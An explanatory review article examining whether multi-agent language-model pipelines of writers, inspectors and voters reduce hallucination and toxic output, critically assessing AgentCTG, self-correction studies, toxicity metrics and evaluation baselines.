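# Whether multi-agent LLM pipelines reduce hallucination and harmful output

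## What are these pipelines, and what would show that they work?

A multi-agent LLM pipeline is a system that generates text through several calls to a language model, each with its own instructions, before releasing the result. Some calls write drafts, some check them against set criteria, and some vote on which version to release. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) summarizes the intuition behind such systems as "more heads catch more errors." However, the calls may all use the same model, and each additional call costs money.

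A large language model, or LLM, is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a short word, a fragment of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. To write a paragraph, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes how models learn both grammar and facts by repeatedly predicting the next token in huge collections of text. No step in the writing process checks whether the finished sentence is true. Because the program usually picks tokens partly by chance, the same question can get different answers on different tries.

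An agent is one or more calls to a language model with its own instructions and role. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for systems with a memory, ways of perceiving their surroundings and tools for acting on them. In a writing pipeline, an agent may be little more than a paragraph of instructions. Jang and colleagues created one of their agents by telling the model that it was a pharmacist on a medical review panel and should focus on drug names, doses, routes and interactions. Several agents can run on one model, so *UnityMAS-O* (2026) treats an agent's role and its model as separate choices.

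A pipeline is a fixed arrangement of agents and ordinary code. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these fixed workflows from systems in which a coordinating agent assigns work as it goes, or in which the arrangement itself changes over time. A module is a part of the pipeline that does one job, such as inspection. It can be a single agent or a combination of agents and code.

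### One leaflet, twelve calls

Suppose a clinic wants a 150-word leaflet for adults starting metformin, a common tablet for type 2 diabetes, and supplies its own fact sheet as the source. Code puts the request, the fact sheet and a writer's instructions into one prompt and sends it to the model three times to get three drafts.

A quality inspector then gets each draft with the fact sheet and a checklist: doses must match the sheet, the wording must be plain, and nothing may encourage patients to stop treatment on their own. The inspector lists errors but does not rewrite the draft. It might report that the fourth sentence tells patients to take the tablet on an empty stomach, although the fact sheet's instruction is to take it with food. Code can do some checks without a language model, such as counting words. It can also check evidence. In the fact-checking system described in *Do More Roles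 or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), agents must quote their evidence, and code checks every quotation against the passage it cites.

The writer then revises its draft using the list of errors. At this step, other pipelines use a reviewer, an agent that reads another agent's draft and returns criticism or a rewritten text. Others use discussion, in which agents read each other's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. Revision can also introduce errors. If the inspector wrongly flags a correct dose, the writer may replace it with a wrong one. This is a small example of what Lin and colleagues describe as hallucinations that propagate and accumulate across steps.

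Finally, three voting agents each read the three revised leaflets and vote for the best. Code counts the votes and releases the winner. Producing the leaflet this way takes twelve model calls (three drafts, three inspections, three revisions and three votes), whereas a single call could have produced a leaflet. AgentCTG, a published system, combines similar modules in one pipeline.

If every revised draft still fails the dose check, the pipeline's code can withhold the leaflet and send the request to a human pharmacist. This is called abstention, which means declining to answer or decide instead of guessing. Pavlíček and colleagues distinguish it from a failed run, in which the procedure hits its time limit or an agent's reply stays unusable. To test whether a system abstains when it should, they remove the decisive evidence and count how often the system still returns a verdict.

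### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false, has no basis, or lacks support in the source the model was given. Huang and colleagues divide hallucinations into factuality failures, which are measured against the world, and faithfulness failures, which are measured against the input or the text itself. The later survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) keeps this division. Jang and colleagues report four kinds of hallucination within it, all of which could appear in a bad metformin leaflet.

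| Kind | What is wrong with the claim | In the leaflet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual contradiction | Known facts refute it | "Metformin is the first-choice medicine for type 1 diabetes" |
| Factual fabrication | No reference supports or refutes it | "Exactly 12% of patients lose their appetite on the third day" |
| Contextual inconsistency | The supplied source contradicts it or does not contain it | "Take it on an empty stomach," where the fact sheet says with food |
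| Logical inconsistency | Another claim in the same text rules it out | "Never miss a dose," then "Skip the dose if you are vomiting" |

Huang and colleagues also count ignoring the instruction as a failure of faithfulness, as when a model asked to translate a question answers it instead. This is a fault, but the answer may contain no false statement.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) disputes the factuality half of this definition. It argues that hallucination means inconsistency with the training data or the input, and that being wrong about the world is a separate problem. In its example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The answer is wrong, since Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it is consistent with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. Conversely,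 if a supplied document places the 2024 Games in Cape Town and the user asks what the document says, answering "Paris" is a hallucination even though the Games were held there.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the definition of hallucination determines what a benchmark measures. The definition also affects the choice of remedy. Bang and colleagues note that abstention prevents invented content without adding any knowledge, whereas fixing an outdated answer takes new information. For a patient, however, an outdated dose is as bad as an invented one, and the wider definition covers both.

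### Harmful output, and why toxicity is only part of it

Harmful output is text that is abusive or biased, or that gives dangerous advice or help. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, defines 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, defamation and specialized advice on health, law, money and elections. In most of the crime and self-harm categories, a response may describe the subject but may not enable, encourage or endorse the act. Hazards are possible sources of harm, and the benchmark does not measure whether anyone was hurt.

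Many experiments use a much narrower measure, a toxicity score. The standard tool has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. A polite leaflet that recommends ten times the safe dose would not count as toxic under this definition.

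The score can misjudge even abusive text. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study the tool, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. The tool scores text without context, misses hateful remarks that depend on background knowledge, and in early evaluations rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. It reads only the first 501 characters, roughly half of a 150-word leaflet. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing versions, and when other researchers rescored an old set of prompts, the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. Toxicity scores from different years therefore can't safely be compared, and nobody will be able to rerun them after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service.

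Broader benchmarks also miss some errors. In the specialized advice category, Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to look for a disclaimer and disregard accuracy. The leaflet with the tenfold dose would pass if it included advice to consult a professional, and a correct leaflet without that advice would fail. Hallucination and harm therefore need separate measurements, even though a sentence in a medical text can be both hallucinated and harmful. Over-refusal, the blocking of acceptable text, also needs its own measurement, because a pipeline could avoid producing harmful leaflets by refusing every request about medicines.

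### Counting the errors

A long text is rarely true or false as a whole. The usual method comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who split a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check each against a chosen reference. They found that even single sentences from ChatGPT were a mixture of supported and unsupported facts in 40% of cases. In its simplest form the measure is

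hallucination rate = claims that fail the check ÷ all claims in the text

If a leaflet makes 20 claims and the reference doesn't support 3 of them, the rate of unsupported claims is 15%. FActScore is the share of claims that the reference supports, 85% in this example, averaged over the prompts that the model answered.

Each part of this fraction depends on a choice:

- **Splitting.** "Take one 500 mg tablet twice a day with food" is one claim or four. If only "with food" is wrong, the sentence fails completely under one split and by a quarter under the other. *DecMetrics* (2025) raises this problem: different splits of the same text give different scores.
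- **Reference.** Jang and colleagues count a claim as fabricated when their references can neither support nor refute it, so a thin reference inflates the count. In a pilot on 336 claims that the first reference had left open, one set of medical passages settled 42% and a larger collection settled 68%. They call their fabrication rate an upper bound for this reason.
- **Weighting.** Min and colleagues give every fact equal weight. A wrong dose costs the leaflet as much as a wrong tablet color.
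- **Averaging.** Jang and colleagues compute the share for each text and then take the mean. A leaflet with one bad claim out of five and another with none out of 45 average to 10%, although only one claim in fifty is bad.

The measure also ignores what a text leaves out. Min and colleagues warn that a model can raise its score by saying less or by abstaining often, since unanswered prompts are excluded from the average. A pipeline whose inspector deletes every doubtful sentence will therefore score well. To interpret the score, readers also need to know how many claims remained and how many requests went unanswered.

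Human checking is expensive (Min and colleagues paid about $4 per short biography), so most experiments now use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the outputs. To validate a judge, researchers have people label a sample of the same items without seeing the judge's labels, then compare the two sets. Two of the researchers on Jang's team did this for 150 factual claims, 100 claims about a source document and 100 pairs of possibly contradictory claims. On the factual claims, the two people chose the same label only 64% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41 between the two people and averaged 0.55 between the judge and each person.

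By that standard the judge is a fair substitute for a human annotator. But the standard is modest, since the humans disagree on a third of the items, and the comparison covered only the judge's first pass, before it searched the larger medical collection. A judge biased toward one system's style is more worrying than one that mislabels at random, because the bias can create a difference between two systems, while random errors mostly blur an existing one. Ghosh and colleagues use several evaluator models together partly to avoid favoring any one developer's systems. Another risk is that a pipeline's inspector, if it runs on the same model as the judge, will remove the errors the judge would detect and leave those that both miss. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same circularity in toxicity research, where Perspective API supplied training labels and was then used to score the resulting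 models.

### What to compare a pipeline with

Even a perfect count of errors can't show whether a pipeline helps without a baseline for comparison. The usual one is the single-call baseline, in which the same model answers once. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) measures workflow lift, the change in accuracy and cost when a multi-agent workflow replaces a single agent while the model, tools and evaluator stay the same. This rules out gains that come from a better model or a more lenient evaluator. It doesn't equalize spending, however, and Pavlíček and colleagues observe that papers on multi-role systems usually offer no cost-matched alternative.

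Suppose the twelve-call leaflet has half the hallucination rate of the one-call leaflet. Dividing the work among a writer, an inspector and a voter might explain the difference, but the pipeline also chose from three drafts, used many more tokens, and had a checklist that was missing from the single call's prompt. Adding the checklist to that prompt would take little effort.

A budget-matched baseline controls for compute by giving a simpler method as many tokens or calls as the pipeline uses. The standard simple method is self-consistency, which asks one model the same question several times independently and takes the most common answer. Pavlíček and colleagues compared their multi-role procedure with a vote of five readings by one model. If a pipeline can't beat self-consistency on the same budget, its gain can't be credited to its roles. The method has to be adapted for leaflets, because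 no two drafts will be identical and so there is no most common one. Eleven independent drafts and one call to choose among them would be a reasonable baseline. Equal numbers of calls can still use quite different numbers of tokens, since a voter reads three leaflets and writes a single digit while a writer produces a whole page.

The remaining comparison is with one call to a stronger model, meaning one that is better at the task, not necessarily one with more parameters. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of roles, but it is the one a clinic with a fixed budget would care about, because a pipeline of small models can beat every other use of those models and still lose to a single answer from a stronger model at the same price.

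There is also a theoretical reason to be cautious about crediting the use of multiple agents for any improvement. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) considers pipelines in which every role runs on the same model. A single conversation with that model can reproduce the pipeline if each step uses the next role's instructions and shows the model the same text and tool results that the role would have seen. With the same sampling settings, the conversation and the separate agents produce the same probability distribution over transcripts. Any benefit of such a pipeline therefore can't come from the number of agents. It might come from the instructions or from the choice of what the model sees at each step. To show that either one helps, an experiment has to change it while holding the model and the budget fixed.

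## How does one system combine all three modules, and what did its tests show?

AgentCTG is a pipeline for controlled text generation, which means writing text with required properties such as a polite tone, a positive sentiment or a maximum length. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2025) developed it at Amap, a navigation platform with more than a billion active users according to its owner, Alibaba (2025). They wanted to rewrite navigation prompts in a character's voice without changing the directions. This is difficult for general-purpose models, which may treat "forward right" as "turn right," for example, and could send a driver down the wrong road.

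### From draft to released text

As in the leaflet example, a writer produces a draft, inspectors report errors and the writer revises, but AgentCTG can repeat the cycle. Zhou and colleagues express the aim of this loop as a loss to reduce:

L = |Q(Oₜ) − Q⋆|

Oₜ is the draft in round t, Q(Oₜ) is its quality according to the inspectors, and Q⋆ is the target quality. In machine learning, a loss usually guides changes to a model's weights, but here the weights stay the same and the writer gets new feedback in each round. Nothing guarantees that the next draft will be better. In one example from *AMEND* (Wang, 2026), a similar pipeline for rewriting abusive messages, the toxicity score rose from 0.08 after the first round to 0.78 after the second. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many rounds their runs took.

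Inspectors are language models too, so they can hallucinate errors. To reduce this risk, AgentCTG gives each inspector one dimension to check, such as coherence, and collects their reports in a shared pool:

pool = Aggregate(Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ)

Each Q is the error report for one dimension. In a centralized design, another agent would summarize the reports for the writer and might lose or distort an error. Pooling removes that step and makes it easy to add inspectors, but it leaves no agent to settle disagreements or discard false alarms. If each inspector wrongly faults 10% of sound drafts, independently of the others, five inspectors would together send back 41% of them.

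Zhou and colleagues also tried voting. Several writers produce drafts, using either different models or repeated calls to one model. Several agents then score every draft, and the system releases the one with the highest total:

final text = argmax over Oᵢ of [v₁(Oᵢ) + v₂(Oᵢ) + … + vₘ(Oᵢ)]

Here vⱼ(Oᵢ) is the score that agent j gives to draft i, and "argmax" means the draft with the largest total score. Adding the scores lets a high score on one criterion make up for a failure on another. Suppose three agents score two metformin leaflets out of 10, one for accuracy, one for plain wording and one for tone. A leaflet with a wrong dose gets 3, 9 and 9, for a total of 21, while an accurate but clumsy one gets 8, 6 and 6, for a total of 20. The system would therefore choose the leaflet with the wrong dose.

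The formula also picks a winner when every draft is bad. AMEND deals with both problems by ranking only candidates that score at least 0.72 out of 1 for preserving the meaning and 0.70 for fluency. If none qualify, it accepts none. This seems like a better rule for text where one kind of error is unacceptable, but Wang didn't test a version that differed only in how it selected the winner, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

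Another variant borrows from genetic algorithms. One agent scores all the drafts and keeps the top half. The system then combines parts of those drafts, randomly changes their words or sentence structure, scores the new drafts and repeats. Random changes are risky when the text gives directions, since swapping "left" for "right" makes it useless.

The remaining module writes prompts. A person supplies a short description of a character and some things the character might say, and an agent expands these into a fuller description. A fresh agent then improvises from the fuller description, and an evaluator judges whether the result fits the original character. If it does, the pipeline treats the fuller description as a good prompt. This tests whether the prompt conveys the character, but not whether it helps the writer preserve directions.

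### Tests with the model held fixed

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) is a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from web text. A model continues each opening, and a classifier scores the continuation for toxicity from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues use two test sets introduced in *Controlled Text Generation for Large Language Model with Dynamic Attribute Graphs* (2024), one with 1,000 randomly sampled openings and one with the 1,000 most toxic.

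The most informative experiment compares two uses of the same model. In one, called INJECTION, the model gets a single prompt that includes the control instruction. In the other, the model runs inside AgentCTG. The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and Qwen-max, a closed model from Alibaba.

| Model | Openings | Toxicity, single prompt | Toxicity, AgentCTG | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
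| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 0.145 | 0.079 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Most toxic | 0.362 | 0.152 | 58% |
| Qwen-max | Random | 0.242 | 0.086 | 64% |
| Qwen-max | Most toxic | 0.271 | 0.197 | 27% |

Toxicity fell in all four comparisons, and the text mostly stayed fluent. Zhou and colleagues estimate fluency by perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, so lower is better. Perplexity rose in only one comparison, from 19.5 to 22.6 for Llama on the most toxic openings. The continuations were about as close in meaning to the openings as they were without the pipeline, or closer, so the pipeline probably didn't reduce toxicity just by changing the subject.

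The single prompt may be a weak baseline, though. In the *Dynamic Attribute Graphs* paper, adding a one-sentence instruction to avoid offensive content raised average toxicity across five older models from 0.131 to 0.153 on random openings and from 0.351 to 0.362 on the most toxic ones. The paper suggests that naming the unwanted content primes a model to produce it. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but Zhou and colleagues report no uncontrolled runs for Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen-max, so readers can't tell whether INJECTION helped or hurt these models.

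The comparison doesn't equalize compute either. Zhou and colleagues could have done this by sampling several continuations from one prompt and keeping the least toxic. They also report no toxicity results with individual modules removed, so readers can't separate the effect of inspection from that of better prompts.

It is unclear what produced the scores. Zhou and colleagues call the tool "Perspective API by Qwen," but Perspective API is a Google product, and Qwen is Alibaba's family of language models. If a Qwen model did the scoring, it may miss the same problems that the Qwen-max inspectors miss.

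The same fixed-model design gave mixed results on sentiment. The system had to continue a negative film review so that it became positive, or the reverse, and a classifier decided whether it succeeded. Compared with a single prompt, AgentCTG raised Llama's success rate from 48% to 63% on negative reviews and from 4% to 47% on positive ones. With Qwen-max, the rate rose from 33% to 90% on negative reviews but fell from 69% to 65% on positive ones.

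When AgentCTG successfully changes the sentiment, the resulting text can also read strangely. In one published sample, a review opens by complaining that "this thing works on no level whatsoever for me," and AgentCTG continues it with "I'm excited to see how this can improve!"

### Why the headline table says less

AgentCTG looks much better in the main toxicity table than in the fixed-model tests. Its toxicity in the table is 0.0186 on random openings and 0.1076 on the most toxic ones, which is 84% and 53% lower than the best earlier method's 0.1136 and 0.2310.

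Most of the earlier methods change the probabilities of individual tokens. *PREADD* (2023), for example, puts a sentence that encourages toxic text before the opening, compares the resulting probabilities with the normal ones, and pushes the output in the opposite direction. Zhou and colleagues don't appear to have rerun any of these methods, since all their baseline toxicity and perplexity figures exactly match the averages in the *Dynamic Attribute Graphs* paper, which cover five older models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. AgentCTG's results in the headline sentiment table match its Qwen-max results, so the headline comparisons seem to compare AgentCTG running on Qwen-max with older methods running on small models. Any difference in results could come from the model, the pipeline or both.

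Copied toxicity scores would be a problem even if the models were comparable, because the older scores date from 2024 or earlier and Perspective API's scores can shift when it is retrained. Hartmann and colleagues note that rescoring with a later version of the API changed the ranking of the 37 models in a widely used toxicity benchmark.

Retests of other controlled-generation systems show that published scores can be unreliable. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, ran such systems on shared data and scored them with the same classifiers. They could compare eight of their results, all for sentiment or topic control, with those in the original papers. The correlation between the original and new scores was only 0.31, and one system's success rate fell from 95% to 51%.

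AgentCTG's own figures are inconsistent too. The headline table and the Qwen-max table give the same perplexity for random openings, 50.15, which suggests that they describe the same run. But toxicity is 0.0186 in one table and 0.086 in the other, more than four times as high. For the most toxic openings, toxicity is 0.1076 in the headline table and 0.197 in the Qwen-max table, and perplexity is 39.20 and 60.86. Zhou and colleagues don't explain these differences. The fixed-model results are safer to use because they compare both methods on the same model, but the discrepancy also casts some doubt on the Qwen-max rows.

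### Human reviewers and the navigation test

The test closest to Amap's work used 50 navigation prompts. Each version of the system had to rewrite them in character while keeping the directions intact and staying within limits such as length. Human reviewers adopted a rewrite if it was ready to use, partly adopted it if it needed edits, and rejected it if it had serious errors or was otherwise unacceptable.

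| Version | Design | Adopted | Partly adopted | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | One agent writes and reflects on its own work | 12.0% | 29.7% | 68.3% |
| v0 | A writer and one inspector | 12.7% | 53.7% | 32.7% |
| v1 | A writer and several specialized inspectors | 17.3% | 36.0% | 46.7% |
| v2 | Writers on different companies' models, with voting | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
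| v3 | The genetic variant | 7.3% | 43.3% | 49.3% |
| AgentCTG | v1 with automatic prompt writing | 33.3% | 36.7% | 30.0% |

The shares in the single-agent row add up to 110%, so at least one must be wrong. Lowering any one of them by ten points would fix the total, so the real adoption rate could be 2%, or the real rejection rate could be 58%. The v0 row adds up to 99%, which is a much smaller problem. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many reviewers there were or whether they knew which version had produced each text.

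With those cautions, a separate inspector does seem to help. Rejections fell from 68% with the single agent to 33% with v0, and the difference would still be large if the true single-agent rate were 58%. But adoption barely changed, and most of the texts that avoided rejection still needed editing.

Splitting the inspection among several agents had a less clear effect. Zhou and colleagues conclude from the step from v0 to v1 that the split reduces hallucination, but they never measured a hallucination rate. Adoption rose from 12.7% to 17.3%, while rejection rose from 32.7% to 46.7%. A rewrite that invents a turn should end up among the rejected texts, so the rise in rejections doesn't support the claim that hallucination fell. It doesn't prove that hallucination increased either, because some of the additional rejections may have had other causes, such as a poor imitation of the character.

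The sample is also small. Most of the percentages are multiples of 1/150, which would fit three judgements for each of the 50 prompts. If so, v1 had 7 more adoptions and 21 more rejections than v0. If all the judgements were independent, the rise in adoption would be only about one standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), and the rise in rejection about two and a half. The evidence that splitting made things worse is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that it helped. Other studies have tested split inspection more directly.

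The voting version, v2, did better than v1, with 28% adopted and 36% rejected. But it also drew its drafts from Qwen, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro. It may have done better because the vote chose well, because one of those models is good at the task, or because different models produce more varied drafts. Comparing the vote with a random pick from the same drafts would have shown how much the vote added. The genetic variant had the lowest adoption rate in the table, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to mutations that don't always improve the text.

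The final version performed best, but its design is unclear. Zhou and colleagues define it as v1 plus automatic prompt writing, but later write that it also includes voting. If the first description is correct, better prompts account for the whole rise in adoption from 17% to 33%. That would be the largest adoption gain between any two versions that differ by one module, and it would come from a module that doesn't check the finished text. A single agent could use the same expanded character description, but Zhou and colleagues don't report testing this. If the final version includes voting, v2 is the closer comparison, and adoption rose by only five percentage points.

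### What "half the tokens" means

Zhou and colleagues report that AgentCTG took four days where the single-agent method took six, and used about half as many tokens to produce the same quantity of high-quality rewrites. It may seem odd that a pipeline with more agents would use fewer tokens. The explanation is that they count the cost of each usable text, including the failed attempts:

tokens per usable text = tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that are usable

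If only adopted texts count as usable, the reported rates imply that the single agent needs about 8.3 attempts per usable text and AgentCTG needs 3. AgentCTG could then use about 1.4 times as many tokens per attempt and still halve the total tokens per usable text. If the single agent's real adoption rate was 2%, it would need 50 attempts, and AgentCTG could use more than eight times as many tokens per attempt and still halve the total. Zhou and colleagues don't publish token counts, so the number of tokens each attempt actually uses is unknown. They also don't say whether partly adopted texts count as high-quality.

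This way of counting suits a company that prepares a library of lines in advance and can discard the bad ones, but not an assistant that has to answer a driver immediately, where every attempt costs money and takes time and nobody is there to choose the good ones. The reduction from six days to four is also hard to apply elsewhere because Zhou and colleagues don't report how many texts or workers were involved. Even with the final version, people had to edit or reject two thirds of the rewrites.

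## Does having a second agent review and rewrite a draft reduce hallucination?

In AgentCTG's navigation test, a separate inspector cut rejections by about half, but the writer still did the rewriting. A reviewer that also rewrites would have to find the error "on an empty stomach" in the metformin leaflet, change it to "with food," and leave the correct sentences alone.

### Finding an error and repairing it

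Review helps only if it fixes more than it breaks. *The Calibration Floor* (2026), which examines self-correction in small and medium-sized models, tracks this with two rates. The repair rate r is the share of wrong answers that review makes right, and the damage rate d is the share of right answers that review makes wrong. If a is the accuracy before review, then

accuracy after review = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

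If 85% of a draft's claims are right, a reviewer that corrects half of the wrong claims but introduces errors into one in ten of the right ones leaves 84% right. Review improves accuracy only if r/d is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the share of claims that are right before review, r is the share of wrong claims the reviewer corrects, and d is the share of right claims it makes wrong. The required ratio rises with the draft's accuracy, so r must be more than about 5.7 times d at 85% accuracy and more than 19 times d at 95%.

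The repair rate also combines the ability to find errors with the ability to fix them. A reviewer that finds 60% of the errors and correctly fixes 80% of those has a repair rate of 48%. Better rewriting can raise that to 60% at most, because the reviewer never tries to fix the errors it misses.

A second agent can appear to correct an answer when it has only fixed the format. Scoring programs mark an answer wrong if they can't parse its format, so reformatting a correct answer raises the score. *The Calibration Floor* shows how to separate this effect from changes in content.

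### Models reviewing their own reasoning

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) report the best-known evidence against review. They had a model answer a question, look for problems in its answer, and then answer again using that feedback. Earlier papers had reported large gains from this method, but in some of them the program used the correct answer to decide when to stop. It never revised a right answer, so the damage rate was zero by design. Huang, Chen and colleagues reproduced those gains, then repeated the test without giving the program the correct answers.

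| Model | Test | First answer | After two rounds of self-correction | With correct answers deciding when to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | School math | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense, multiple choice | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Facts from several documents | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4 | School math | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense, multiple choice | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
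| GPT-4 | Facts from several documents | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Some of these drops are small. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions on each of the first two tests, so its two-point drop on common sense is four questions. GPT-3.5's drop from 76% to 42% covers 1,221 questions and is too large to be chance. Huang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often looked relevant and that asking for a review led the model to switch to one of them.

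The effect of review depended on how the request was worded. The worst wording greatly reduced accuracy. The best wording, which asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain why, left its math score almost unchanged at 91.0%, compared with 91.5% before review, a difference of one question.

Review also did poorly given that one round takes three model calls. In a separate experiment by the same team, using a slightly older GPT-3.5, self-consistency with three calls raised math accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%.

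Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, traced the problem to finding logical mistakes, which the models they tested struggled to do even in clear-cut cases. When the researchers supplied the location of the mistake, the models could usually use it, and performance improved on all five reasoning tasks. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models had trouble even when given a correct solution. Comparing a dose with a fact sheet is simpler than following a student's algebra, so models may have less trouble finding errors in a leaflet.

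### Newer reasoning models

GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 are now old. Newer reasoning models write out long working before they answer, often with checks. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in that working and let the models continue. On school math problems, models from the R1 family reached the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases while the planted error stayed in the text, and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, another small model, openly corrected the error in 43% of the school problems and 82% of a harder set.

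These models can evidently recover from errors, which is more encouraging than the 2023 results. But silent recovery is of little use in a writing pipeline. A math benchmark scores only the final number, whereas a wrong sentence left in a leaflet will reach the patient. The experiment also tested a model continuing its own work, which is a different task from criticizing a finished draft.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one. The paper's explanation is that strong models avoid the easy errors, so the errors they do make are harder to fix. The comparison covers only three models, and a lower correction rate doesn't mean lower final accuracy. But if the explanation is right, tests in which weak models write the drafts will overstate how much review helps strong ones.

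*Reflective Recovery* and *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, both from September 2026, still describe unaided self-correction as unreliable, although the studies they cite for this claim are from 2023 to 2025.

Most of this evidence concerns reasoning, where the question usually contains everything the model needs. Hallucination is partly a different problem. A model that never learned the right dose can't recover it by rereading the draft, so it needs outside evidence such as the clinic's fact sheet. On the other hand, it may be able to recognize that it knows nothing about a subject. (Jang and colleagues tested self-correction on clinical tasks, where they could count hallucinated claims as well as right answers.)

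### 4,900 runs about one invented artist

Kwartler, Berman and Aqrawi (2024), in *Good Parenting is all you need*, tested whether a reviewer can recognize a made-up subject. They prompted a model to write a blog post about "the Danish artist Flipfloppidy," who doesn't exist. A second model reviewed the post for hallucinations and factual errors, and the writer could then revise it. They ran every combination of writer and reviewer from seven models 100 times, for a total of 4,900 runs.

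Most models wrote about the fictional artist as a real person. The stronger reviewers almost always objected, and the stronger writers successfully revised 85% to 100% of their drafts after feedback. Llama 3 70B, for example, identified the hallucination in 98% of cases and corrected its text in 86%. Mixtral, a weaker model, identified it in 55% and corrected its text in 46%. Gemma 7B detected no hallucinations in several pairings.

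This is evidence that a capable model can detect fabrications when it reviews a draft it wrote itself. But the writer also has to act on the criticism, and Llama 3 70B failed in more cases at revision than at detection.

Repeating one prompt 4,900 times shows how consistently each pair of models handles Flipfloppidy, but it can't show how the same pair would handle another artist, let alone a wrong dose in an otherwise accurate leaflet. The name itself is a strong hint, and the whole post depends on one false assumption.

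The design can't measure false alarms either. A reviewer should object to every post that treats Flipfloppidy as real, so one that objected to everything would get a perfect detection score. Adding obscure but real Danish artists would have exposed such a reviewer. In the formula above, the experiment measures something close to r and gives no information about d.

The criteria for a successful revision are also unclear. In one published example, GPT-4o dropped Flipfloppidy and wrote about Asger Jorn, a real Danish painter. This removed the invention but didn't answer the request, and saying that no such artist could be found would have been more useful. In another example, GPT-4 Turbo kept writing about Flipfloppidy but presented the artist as fictional, which Kwartler and colleagues call a success. When Gemma did something similar, they described its revision as largely unchanged and used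 it to illustrate weak performance. Gemma may have labeled the fiction less clearly, but the paper gives no rule that separates the two cases.

### A score that rewarded disclaimers

Treating fiction labels as corrections is a bigger problem in *Hallucination Mitigation Using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks* (Gosmar and Dahl, first released in 2025 and heavily revised in November 2026). Gosmar and Dahl used 310 prompts about invented subjects, such as an underwater kingdom ruled by coral. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each prompt, and two GPT-4o reviewers rewrote the answer one after the other. The first reviewer also gave the second a note about what seemed to be hallucinated and why.

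The writer's instructions told it "Do not ever add any explicit disclaimer" where content was speculative or fictional. Both reviewers' instructions told them to add such disclaimers, even repetitive ones. Another GPT-4o agent then scored all three texts on four measures:

- **Claim density (C):** statements that read as verifiable facts, per 100 words.
- **Grounding references (G):** appeals to real-world evidence, such as "historical records."
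- **Disclaimer frequency (D):** mentions that the content is fictional, per 100 words.
- **Contextualization (X):** statements that the scenario has no real-world basis, adjusted for length.

Lower totals are supposed to mean less hallucination. With the equal weights and three agents in this experiment, the corrected formula is

score = (C + G − D − X) ÷ 12

The score rewards disclaimers twice, as D and as X. Its improvement is unsurprising, because the pipeline forbade disclaimers at the first step and required them at the next two.

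The 2025 version also had a sign error. By its own definition, fewer grounding references are better, because citing evidence for an imaginary kingdom makes the invention more convincing. Yet the formula subtracted G, so that false appeals to evidence improved the score. The effect is easy to see in the first answer about the "lost Library of Avencord," which scored 0.2 for C and 0.1 for each of the others:

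original: (0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1) ÷ 12 = −0.0083

corrected: (0.2 + 0.1 − 0.1 − 0.1) ÷ 12 = +0.0083

The second reviewer's rewrite scored 0.1 for C, 0.2 for G, 0.3 for D and 0.4 for X, which gives −0.0667 under the original formula and −0.0333 under the corrected one. The 2025 version reported the change from −0.0083 to −0.0667 as a 700% reduction. Across all prompts, it reported improvements of 826% after the first review and 2,737% after the second.

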